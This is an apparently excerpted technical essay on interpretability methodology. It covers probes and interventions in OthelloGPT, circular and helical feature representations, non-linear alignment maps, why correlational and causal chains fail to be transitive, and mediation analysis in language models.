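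Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

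Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across layers. Always guessing a square's most common colour at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest | Highest |
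|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A disc's colour depends on its owner and on whose turn it is. A small non-linear probe can compute colour from these two variables, but a linear probe cannot. If each variable is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, colour is the product of owner and turn. When owner and turn are independent and each takes its two values equally often, colour is uncorrelated with either, so a linear probe that decodes owner and turn perfectly still learns nothing about colour.

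The linear probe for black and white still scored 75% because some of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares such probes with a baseline that predicts the board from the moves without working out which discs changed colour. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks these changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score.

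Both groups also intervened on the network's activations. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to change the activations until their non-linear probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then counted the errors in the network's top predictions, which were predicted moves that would be illegal on the altered board and legal moves missing from the predictions. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

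Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at several layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_{\text{mine}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Editing too few layers did not work, perhaps because later layers undid the change or still had access to earlier information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that interventions along linear directions changed the predicted moves, and that the effect appeared about halfway through the network.

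Li and colleagues' intervention worked well even though its labels do not match the network's encoding, because the player to move is fixed in any single position, and changing a black disc to white therefore always changes its owner too. The intervention showed that the network uses information about the discs, but it could not distinguish encoding by colour from encoding by owner, and so could not confirm that the encoding was non-linear.

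### Does the network track a board or apply local rules?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then finds the legal moves. One objection is that the network may instead apply many local rules, such as "if C4 was just played, D4 is yours and E4 is mine, then D4 becomes mine". Since each layer adds to the residual stream, hundreds of these rules could write to the same "mine" direction. A probe would read only their sum, which would not show whether the rules cover every case or only the common ones.

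Nanda and colleagues found some evidence of shortcuts. They used their probes to find the first layer at which the whole board was correct, and applied the network's output layer to intermediate layers to find the first at which all the legal moves were correct. From about the thirtieth move, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The same thing happened when they required only the discs that make each move legal to be correct. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rule about empty squares and their neighbours may often be enough. However, editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using that representation.

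*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applies a more demanding test by training Othello networks further on small datasets with randomly generated outputs and checking how they extrapolate. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that generalises from the board should give similar outputs for both. The networks did not do this on new tasks, although they had almost always produced legal moves in the original one.

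This result is consistent with the interventions, because an activation that contains the board also contains other information about the moves, and further training may draw on that instead. There is strong evidence that the network uses disc ownership to choose moves, but neither accurate probes nor successful edits to single squares can establish whether it has a general procedure for updating the board.

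*MetaOthello* (2026) shows that the linear code is not specific to one set of rules. In networks trained on several variants of Othello, linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every variant, though less well than in networks trained on only one.

### What a failed probe shows

The linear probe's failure to find black and white was a correct result about that label, but it was a mistake to conclude that the network had no linear code for the board. When a linear probe fails, the network may lack the information, hold it at another layer or position, or encode it non-linearly. The network may also linearly encode a different feature, from which the label can be obtained only by further calculation.

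When a linear probe fails, a non-linear probe helps to show why. If it also fails, even with plenty of data, the information is probably missing or hard to extract. If it succeeds, as it did for Othello, the representation contains the information, but the probe may have computed the last step itself.

A researcher who suspects that the label is a product of two features can also split the data. When it is black's turn, every black disc is "mine", so a linear probe trained only on those positions would predict colour well. The same probe would give the wrong colour for almost every disc on white's turn. That pattern would show how the network encodes the discs, without anyone having to guess the encoding first.

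As with the binary and decimal codes, a probe's success at predicting a label does not prove that the label matches the network's own quantity. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron encodes squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly, and they see no neutral way to decide which is the natural feature. If the distances are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, a linear probe on this neuron still predicts distance with an $R^2$ of 0.94.

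### Days and months on a circle

The clearest challenges to the strong version concern features whose values do not lie on a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year on circles. In an idealised version, day $d$, counted from Monday as 0, sits at

$$h(d) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

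How well a linear probe performs depends on what it is trained to predict. A seven-way linear classifier can identify every day perfectly, because each day is the furthest point on the circle in its own direction. A linear regression that predicts the day's number has an $R^2$ of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the most distant numbers. A linear classifier can separate the weekend from the other days, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because no straight line cuts off only those three points.

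None of these scores would reveal the circle by itself, and an intervention along one direction can give a confusing result. Suppose a researcher replaces only the first coordinate of a Monday activation with that of a Thursday activation. The activation moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(-0.90, 0)$, which lies inside the circle, halfway between Thursday and Friday. Replacing both coordinates would give the Thursday activation.

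Whether circles refute the hypothesis depends on how "linear" is defined. The survey lists them as counterexamples. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats a circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension, because it lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. The paper reported no known pretrained large language model with a causal variable that was non-linear in its stricter sense. Under either definition, someone using probes has to intervene on the whole plane.

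### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition on a helix, a curve that rises steadily as it winds round. A simple helix for a number $n$ is

$$h(n) = \left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

The first coordinate gives the size of the number, and the other two give its last digit. A regression for $n$ has an $R^2$ of 1 and uses only the first coordinate, so it doesn't reveal the circle. If a researcher changes 37 to 52 by moving along the regression's direction, the activation encodes the size of 52 but the last digit of 37. Later layers that compute the last digit of a sum could then produce the wrong digit, even though a probe for the number's size outputs exactly 52.

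A probe's predictions can correlate highly with the true numbers and still be imprecise. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained ridge regressions to predict the logarithm of each number. The probes had very high $R^2$ scores at every layer, yet fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number.

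The wide range of numbers explains much of this. Numbers of each digit length were equally common in the data. If the numbers within each length are spread evenly, a probe that uses only a number's digit count reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.99 on the logarithm. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions fell into horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they were much closer to the true values, so the model had added information beyond length.

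Zhu and colleagues also found that probes with a hidden layer did no better than linear probes, and concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. But they compared the probes only on predicting overall size. A helix would give the same result, because its size coordinate is already linear, so a non-linear probe would not improve the prediction.

Their interventions show that a probe can read a value that the model doesn't use. At the digit "3" in "1234", a probe can read 123, the value of the number so far. To test what that position contributes to the sum, they replaced its activation with one from the number 9999. If the model had used the value of the number so far, the sum should have changed as if 1234 had become 9994. Instead, it changed as if only the third digit had become 9, making the number 1294.

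They also steered the model's answers by adding the probe's direction. The best setting succeeded in 73% of cases, but any larger answer counted as a success. This result supports a causal role for approximate size but doesn't show how the model gets the exact digits.

### Position codes in recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat the sequence. The networks stored symbols from different positions at different sizes instead of in different directions. This kind of code is called an *onion* because a network has to remove one layer to read the next.

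A version with a single number shows why it defeats a linear probe. Let two symbols $s_1$ and $s_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal chances, and let the network store

$$h = s_1 + 0.1\, s_2$$

The sign of $h$ gives $s_1$, and the sign of what remains after subtracting $s_1$ gives $s_2$, so the network has kept both symbols. But a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.99 for $s_1$ and only 0.01 for $s_2$, so a researcher might conclude that the network had lost the second symbol. An interchange intervention would not correct this mistake, because there is only one direction, and swapping along it changes both symbols.

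If the $z_i$ are allowed to be negative, this code also satisfies the formula for the linear representation hypothesis, since $h$ is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a feature. It fails only the second requirement, that a linear probe can read each feature.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

If networks sometimes use onions and other non-linear codes, the obvious remedy is to let the search for a feature use non-linear functions. Sutter and colleagues show why this is dangerous. In their terms, an *alignment map* $\phi$ is an invertible function that turns an activation into a new set of coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs and then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get back to an activation. DAS allows only rotations as maps. If any invertible function is allowed, their theorem says that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm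 for the task, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map so that it does the algorithm's work. By condition 2, an activation identifies its input, so a map can turn it into a pair $(v, r)$. The first part, $v$, is the value of the algorithm's variable on that input, and $r$ uses the spare unit to record which input it was. Swapping $v$ from a source input $s$ into a base input $b$ gives

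$$(v_b,\ r_b) \to (v_s,\ r_b)$$

If the two values of $v$ are the same, nothing changes, and the network's own answer is right by condition 5. If they differ, the new pair never occurs in an ordinary run. The map can therefore send it to any activation that is not already taken, and the proof uses one from which the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. Condition 3 guarantees that a suitable activation exists, and condition 1 ensures there is room for all the pairs. The resulting map is a giant lookup table that gives the right answer for every swap, whatever the network computes.

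Such a table would be useless if no one could learn it from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on real networks. One task, which Makelov and colleagues also used, was to complete a sentence with the name that had appeared only once. On Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The models with random weights violate condition 5, so the theorem does not cover them, and this result is a separate experimental finding.

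Conclusions about where a network stores a variable also depended on the type of map. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, rotations matched the algorithm well in the first layer and much less well in the third, but with non-linear maps this difference disappeared. A researcher who used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the intermediate results separately.

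### Simpler maps and other ways out

Training did reduce how complex a map had to be. The largest Pythia model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was already almost perfect before then and remained so afterward. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. The rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

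This suggests that training gives the intermediate variable a simpler form, much as the layers of an image classifier make its classes easier to separate. Sutter and colleagues say the pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

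Researchers can address this dilemma by reporting the accuracy of several maps, from simple to complex, for both the trained network and copies with random weights. A simple map that works only on the trained network is better evidence than a complex one that works on both. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes of different sizes, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow.

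Testing on new kinds of input also helps guard against memorisation, because a lookup table need not work on inputs outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy was low. A map that transfers to new names is harder to explain as memorisation, although it could still have learned a general rule that the network does not use.

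A researcher with independent evidence that a feature is linear can also restrict the search to linear maps, a choice Sutter and colleagues suggest making case by case. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that this restriction does not prevent false matches. It proves that, under certain conditions, linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the researcher's algorithm, and it finds such cases in experiments. In one, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible linear maps, but those maps were more likely to produce false pathways like this one.

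## Why sound steps can fail to combine

A chained inference can fail even when good evidence supports each step. A probe's output may predict an intermediate feature well, and that feature may predict a target well, even when the probe's output is unrelated to the target. The same problem can arise with interventions, where changing one feature may change a second, and changing the second may change the output, but changing the first leaves the output as it was.

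### Correlations along a chain

Suppose a probe's output $X$ has a correlation of 0.8 with an intermediate feature $Y$, the difficulty of a question, and $Y$ has a correlation of 0.5 with a target $Z$, the number of mistakes a model makes on the question. The correlation between $X$ and $Z$ can then lie anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.92.

A post called *when is correlation transitive* derives this range. Scale all three variables to mean 0 and variance 1, and call the known correlations $a$ and $b$. Then $X$ and $Z$ each split into a part that $Y$ predicts linearly and a remainder uncorrelated with $Y$:

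$$X = aY + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;U \qquad Z = bY + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;V$$

The remainders $U$ and $V$ also have mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the two equations and taking the average gives

$$\rho_{XZ} = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\rho_{UV}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The known correlations put no limit on $\rho_{UV}$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, the result is $0.4 \pm 0.52$.

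When $a$ and $b$ are positive, $\rho_{XZ}$ is certain to be positive only if $ab$ is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling $a^2b^2$ turns this condition into

$$a^2 + b^2 > 1$$

Here the squares add up to only 0.89. For a guaranteed positive result, the probe's correlation with difficulty would have to exceed 0.87.

The low end of the range is possible because a probe's errors can be systematic. Suppose the probe's output also rises with question length, and that among equally difficult questions, longer ones contain more hints and lead to fewer mistakes. The remainders $U$ and $V$ are then negatively correlated, which can cancel the positive correlation that difficulty produces.

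Addition gives an example exactly at the limit. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent numbers with the same variance, and let $Y$ be their sum. $X$ and $Z$ each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with $Y$, so the squared correlations add up to 1, and the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is 0. A probe that reads only $X$ would predict $Y$ fairly well, and $Y$ would predict $Z$ equally well, but the probe's output would contain no information about $Z$.

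Sound steps can also fail to combine in ordinary data. *Paradoxes in Film Ratings* examines a sample in which newer films tend to be longer (a correlation of 0.509) and longer films tend to have higher ratings (0.318). Yet the correlation between year and rating is −0.148, too small in this sample to distinguish from zero.

The post on correlation also proves that the average result is $ab$ if the three variables are random directions in space. A researcher who knew nothing else about the variables could therefore guess 0.4 in the first example. But a probe, a feature and a target are not random directions, and a confound can easily make the remainders correlate. The average is also small when the correlations are weak, since two correlations of 0.3 give only 0.09.

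In longer chains, the guarantee disappears even when every correlation is high. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and in the worst case the angles add up. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26°. Three such links guarantee a correlation of at least 0.22 between the ends, but with four it could be as low as −0.23.

Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out which pairs of correlations among three variables guarantee a chosen level for the third correlation, and consider what this means for variables from different studies. The guarantee applies only if both correlations hold in the same population. If labels for the target are available, measuring the probe's correlation with the target directly is much safer.

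### Adding up error rates

Error rates for yes-or-no properties combine more predictably. Suppose that on one set of examples, the probe disagrees with the intermediate feature 5% of the time, and the feature disagrees with the target 10% of the time. Wherever the probe disagrees with the target, at least one of those two disagreements must occur. The probe therefore disagrees with the target on at most 15% of the examples:

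$$P(X \neq Z) \le P(X \neq Y) + P(Y \neq Z)$$

This bound holds however the errors are related. If the two kinds of error are independent, the combined error rate is 14%, because two wrong steps cancel out when there are only two possible values. If they overlap as much as possible, the rate is 5%. The worst case grows with the length of the chain, so ten steps with 5% error each can have a combined error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes.

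The bound fails if the two rates come from different data. If a researcher measured the probe's 5% error rate on trivia questions and the feature's 10% rate on conversations with users, the probe's error rate on the conversations could be anything. For example, Devbunova's standard probe for evaluation awareness was nearly always right on the original prompts but nearly always wrong on the chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions.

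A similar mismatch can occur without any new data. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (Neufeld and Poole, 1988) discusses emus, which are birds but don't fly, although birds usually do. The share of birds that fly is an average over all birds, and emus are too few to affect it much. $P(\text{flies} \mid \text{emu})$ can therefore be zero even when $P(\text{bird} \mid \text{emu})$ and $P(\text{flies} \mid \text{bird})$ are both high. Similarly, a feature may usually lead to a certain output, but not on the inputs where a probe detects it.

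### Rare targets

A probe with a low total error rate can also be nearly useless for finding a rare target. Suppose a probe flags harmful requests, and a researcher uses its flags to predict which requests a model will refuse. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the probe correctly classifies 95% of each kind. The model refuses 90% of the harmful requests, whether or not the probe flags them, and none of the harmless ones.

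On the test set, 95% of the flagged requests are harmful, and the model refuses 90% of those. About 86% of flags therefore correctly predict a refusal. But suppose that only one request in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use. The table shows what happens with 100,000 requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
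| Flagged and refused | about 86 | 0 | about 86 |

Only 1.7% of the flagged requests end in a refusal. The probe and the model have the same error rates on each kind of request as before, but harmless requests are now so common that a 5% error rate on them produces far more flags than all the harmful requests do.

The additive bound still holds, because the flags disagree with the refusals on only about 5% of all requests. But a rule that never predicted a refusal would be wrong on 0.09% of them. Researchers should report the rates of false alarms and missed cases separately, and calculate what those rates imply given the expected share of positive cases. For half of the flags here to be right about harm, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low with any precision would take several thousand harmless test requests.

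### When evidence does pass along a chain

Evidence $a$ *confirms* a claim $c$ if it makes the claim more likely than it was before. As with correlation, $a$ may confirm $b$ and $b$ may confirm $c$ although $a$ does not confirm $c$. But confirmation does pass along the chain if $b$ *screens off* $a$ from $c$, which means that for anyone who already knows whether $b$ is true, $a$ adds nothing to a prediction of $c$:

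$$P(c \mid a, b) = P(c \mid b) \qquad P(c \mid a, \neg b) = P(c \mid \neg b)$$

Here $\neg b$ means that $b$ is false. For a probe, $a$ is a positive output, $b$ is the presence of the intermediate feature, and $c$ is the presence of the target. Neufeld and Poole prove the result from an equation that screening off makes possible:

$$P(c \mid a) - P(c \mid \neg a) = \big[P(c \mid b) - P(c \mid \neg b)\big]\,\big[P(b \mid a) - P(b \mid \neg a)\big]$$

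If $a$ confirms $b$ and $b$ confirms $c$, both brackets are positive, and so is their product. Each step also weakens the evidence. If the brackets are 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the target is only 0.4 higher after a positive output than after a negative one. For correlations, the corresponding condition is that $U$ and $V$ are uncorrelated, and the correlation between the ends is then exactly $ab$.

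Evidence can confirm a conclusion, by raising its probability, without making it likely. In the refusal example, the harmfulness of a request screens off the flag from the refusal, and a flag confirms that the model will refuse. The flag raises the probability of refusal about nineteenfold, but only from 0.09% to 1.7%.

A researcher can test for screening off by taking examples with the same true value of the intermediate feature and checking whether the probe's output still predicts the target. It often will, because an activation contains information about many features and the probe may pick up some of the others. For example, the probe might flag blunt harmful requests more reliably than disguised ones, and the model might also refuse blunt requests more often.

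In that case the extra information does not undermine the inference, because a flag makes refusal more likely even among harmful requests. Confirmation can fail only when the extra information makes the conclusion less likely, as with emus, which are less likely to fly than other birds. The inference in the addition example fails because the sum does not screen off the two numbers from each other. Someone who knows the sum can work out the second number from the first.

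### Causes of causes

Effects established by intervention do not always combine either. One feature can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. Mueller makes this argument about *counterfactual dependence*, the relation in which one event would not have happened without another. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

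A network with two lines of computation can behave in the same way:

$$B = A \qquad \text{output} = B - A$$

Suppose $A$ is 1, so that $B$ is 1 and the output is 0. Setting $A$ to 0 changes $B$ to 0, so $A$ affects $B$. Setting only $B$ to 0 changes the output to −1, so $B$ affects the output. But when a researcher sets $A$ to 0 and lets $B$ change with it, the output stays at 0. Probes would decode both features perfectly and each link would pass its own intervention test, but $A$ has no effect on the output.

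In a transformer, $A$'s direct effect on the output can cancel its effect through $B$, because later layers can read both $A$ and $B$ from the residual stream. Measuring the size of each effect doesn't rule this out. In this example, the effect through $B$ is $+1$ and the direct effect is $-1$, so they sum to zero although neither is small. Mueller notes that $A$ can strongly influence $B$, and $B$ can strongly influence the output, while $A$ has very little influence on the output.

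Real language models show partial cancellation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda, who found MLP neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier attention head's effect, and do so less when the head is ablated. Ablating the head removes both its contribution and some or most of this counteraction, so the output changes less than it would if the neurons had stayed the same. Overdetermination, where another cause is enough to produce the same output, can also hide an effect.

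### Conditions for a causal chain

Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient conditions for causality to be transitive*, gives two conditions that together guarantee that if $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$, then $A$ causes $C$:

1. Every causal path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$.
2. For every value that $B$ can take, some value of $A$ produces it.

The boulder example violates the first condition because the boulder can kill the hiker as well as make the hiker duck. The small network violates it because its output also depends directly on $A$.

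Another of Halpern's examples shows why the first condition is not enough. A dog bites a man's right hand, so he uses his left hand to press the button that sets off a bomb. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and the bomb would not have gone off if he had not pressed the button. But the bite did not cause the explosion, because without it he would have pressed the button with his right hand. The bite affects the bomb only through the button, as the first condition requires, but he presses the button whether or not the dog bites him.

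Sound steps can also fail to combine when a researcher tests $B$ with a swap from a very different input. Suppose $A$ is always 0 or 1, $B = A + 1$, and the network answers "yes" whenever $B$ is above zero. Setting $B$ to 0 changes the answer, but $A$ can only make $B$ equal to 1 or 2, and the answer is "yes" for both. To test the chain, the researcher has to give $B$ the value it takes when $A$ changes.

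Mueller expects few pairs of components in a network to meet Halpern's conditions. Many neurons influence $B$ at once, so a single neuron can rarely set $B$ to every value. The number of paths from $A$ to the output also grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so a component rarely lies on every path.

The residual stream at the end of a layer is an exception, if we take the whole vector at every token position. Everything an earlier feature contributes to the next-token prediction has to pass through those vectors. Mueller concludes that causal chains through the whole residual vector would be transitive. This conclusion needs qualifying in light of Halpern's second condition, because changing one earlier feature cannot produce every possible activation. Swapping in an activation from an unrelated input may change the output even if changing the feature never could. But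 if the researcher copies in exactly the activation that results from changing the feature, the effect on the output must be the same as that of changing the feature.

This guarantee is of little use for interpretation. The statement "The feature changed the activation at layer 12, and the activation affected the output" is true of every earlier feature that affects the output, and it does not identify what the network computed in between. Neurons, attention heads and SAE features are easier to interpret, but earlier features can usually affect the output without acting through them.

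### Succession features in Pythia-70M

A method that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can miss the early steps of a computation, because the effects of those steps may not carry through to the output. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues had earlier looked for the SAE features that make the model continue a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They found two contributing mechanisms, one that copies earlier elements of the list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence.

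The second mechanism seemed to begin at a single SAE feature in layer 3, with nothing before it to explain how the model recognised a sequence. Mueller ran the same search again but measured effects on this feature instead of on the output. The new search found a chain of earlier features:

- **Layer 0:** features that respond to particular numbers.
- **Layer 1:** features that respond to sequences of numbers in any order.
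- **Layer 2:** features that respond to increasing sequences.

A parallel chain starts with features for all commas and narrows to features for commas in lists of numbers. These earlier features explain how the model builds the succession feature, and they suggest that the succession feature responds mainly to numerical sequences rather than to every kind of ordered list. Mueller named the features by hand after looking at what activates them, so the description of each step is less certain than its effect on the next.

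The wider search also added features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the examples in this dataset more than a general method of counting. Including every local effect would soon make the result too large to understand. Mueller suggests using more varied data and checking the findings on separate datasets that differ in controlled ways. The components that affect the output directly may be enough for editing or pruning a model, but predicting how it will behave on new inputs also requires some of the earlier steps.

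Mueller recommends reading each arrow in such a diagram, by default, as a claim about only the two components it connects. Arrows from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to the output do not establish that $A$ affects the output.

### Testing the links together

A claim that one feature affects the output through another needs an experiment that involves all three. Researchers change the first feature, check with a probe that the second changes as predicted, and measure the effect on the output. They then repeat the change while holding the second feature at its original value. If the effect on the output disappears, it depended on the change in the second feature.

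In the *Frankenstein* example, the first feature is the book and the second is its author. The table shows three runs of a network that answers where the author was born. In the second and third runs, the researcher replaces an early layer's information about the book with information from a question about *Ulysses*.

| Book | Author in a middle layer | Answer if the network looks up the author's birthplace | Answer if the network links the book directly to a city |
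|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | Mary Shelley | London | London |
| Changed to *Ulysses* | Changes to James Joyce | Dublin | Dublin |
| Changed to *Ulysses* | Held at Mary Shelley | London | Dublin |

In the second run, both networks give the same result: a probe detects the new author and the answer changes as predicted. Their results differ only in the third run.

Statisticians call this *mediation analysis*, and the second feature is the *mediator*. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses it to study how models answer two-step questions, dividing the total effect of the input into an indirect effect through the mediator and a direct effect that goes around it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) writes the direct effect of changing the first feature from $a$ to $a^*$ as

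$$\mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a^*, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a))\big]$$

where $Y$ is the output and $M(a)$ is the value of the mediator before the change. The run with the second feature held fixed measures exactly this quantity.

A convenient summary is the share of the effect that disappears when the researcher blocks the change:

$$\text{mediated fraction} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{change}} - \Delta_{\text{block}}}{\Delta_{\text{change}}}$$

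Here $\Delta_{\text{change}}$ is the effect on the output of changing the first feature, and $\Delta_{\text{block}}$ is the effect that remains when the second feature is held fixed. The fraction is misleading if the effects along two routes cancel. In the network with $B = A$, changing $A$ from 1 to 0 has no effect on the output, so the fraction is undefined, but the same change has a direct effect of $+1$ when $B$ is held at 1. Both effects should therefore appear alongside the fraction.

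It is difficult to choose how much of the activation to hold fixed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a steering direction in one layer, records how the residual stream shifts in later layers, and subtracts the whole shift at one of those layers in a third run. This removes nearly all of the steering effect on the model's preference for a correct answer over a suggested one. But if the subtraction covers every token position, it restores the original activation, so the effect must vanish in any transformer. To support a claim about a particular feature, the researcher has to block only that feature's subspace and show that blocking other subspaces of the same size leaves most of the effect.

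Some experiments test only part of the chain. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) switches off an SAE feature and checks whether a matching feature further along switches off too, which tests the link between the features but not their effect on the output. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) shows why the output must be measured separately. Steering a 32-billion-parameter model moved the decoded value of the intended mathematical concept in the right direction for 48 of 53 concepts, but the text changed much less. In one comparison, a judge rated the text "same" 95–98% of the time, even though the decoded value had moved.

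Finding that the effects of two changes don't add up is not enough to show a chain. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) measures the interaction between two connections as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. An interaction can arise because changing the later connection overwrites the effect of changing the earlier one, or because two parallel contributions meet in a later non-linear step. In a chain, holding the later feature fixed cancels the effect of changing the earlier one, but changing the later feature still has an effect when the earlier one is held fixed.

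Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, carried out the blocking step in AION-1, a model trained on observations of stars and galaxies. They used the model to predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance. Adding images to measurements of total brightness raised the $R^2$ from 0.869 to 0.931, and most of this improvement depended on one attention head in the first layer. Ablating this head lowered the $R^2$ by 0.052, while ablating the next most important head in that layer lowered it by 0.003.

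Zhang and colleagues then tested whether later heads pass on the first-layer head's effect. Four later heads had small but reliable effects of their own on the dustiest galaxies, where the first-layer head mattered most. They ablated the first-layer head again while holding all four at their original outputs. Holding them fixed removed only 3% of the ablation's effect on those galaxies, about as much as holding four control heads fixed. The effect therefore doesn't depend mainly on these four heads. It may travel through MLPs, through many weak connections together, or directly along the residual stream. Since Zhang and colleagues could not identify what the first-layer head computes, they had no decoded second feature to check.

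When an effect survives blocking, the block may have failed. In the same model, Zhang and colleagues applied LEACE to the first layer's output, averaged over tokens, to erase linear information about how spread out a galaxy looks. The $R^2$ of a probe for this property fell from 0.903 to 0, but after the next layer's attention step, a new probe recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. The later layer could have rebuilt the property from individual tokens or from non-linear traces. The erasure still lowered the $R^2$ of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control, so the recovered information was not a full substitute. To block a feature, a researcher may therefore have to hold it fixed in several layers.

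## Inferring multi-step reasoning from decoded intermediate answers

In research on language models, the commonest chained inference starts from a decoded bridge entity. In the *Frankenstein* example, a probe finds "Mary Shelley", and the researcher concludes that the model first found the author and then used her name to answer "London". If the model works this way, three predictions follow:

1. "Mary Shelley" is present before the layer in which the model looks up the birthplace.
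2. Her name is present at a token from which that lookup can read. Attention never carries information back to earlier tokens, and each layer can read only what earlier layers have written.
3. Swapping in James Joyce changes the answer to "Dublin", while swapping in "Mary Shelley" from a question about *The Last Man* changes nothing.

A probe can check only the first two, and only roughly, because it shows when and where a name can be decoded but not when later layers read it.

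### Networks trained on multi-step questions

Researchers can rule out a direct association between *Frankenstein* and London by training a network only on invented facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 invented people in five groups of 100, with 20 relations such as "teacher" linking each person to people in the next group. A 12-layer network with GPT-2's architecture learned to answer questions that chain up to four relations, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?"

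After training on 2 million of the 16 million possible four-step questions, the network answered all the held-out ones correctly. With 20,000 training questions, it scored 2%, although its training data included all the individual facts. Learning the facts evidently does not guarantee that a network can chain them.

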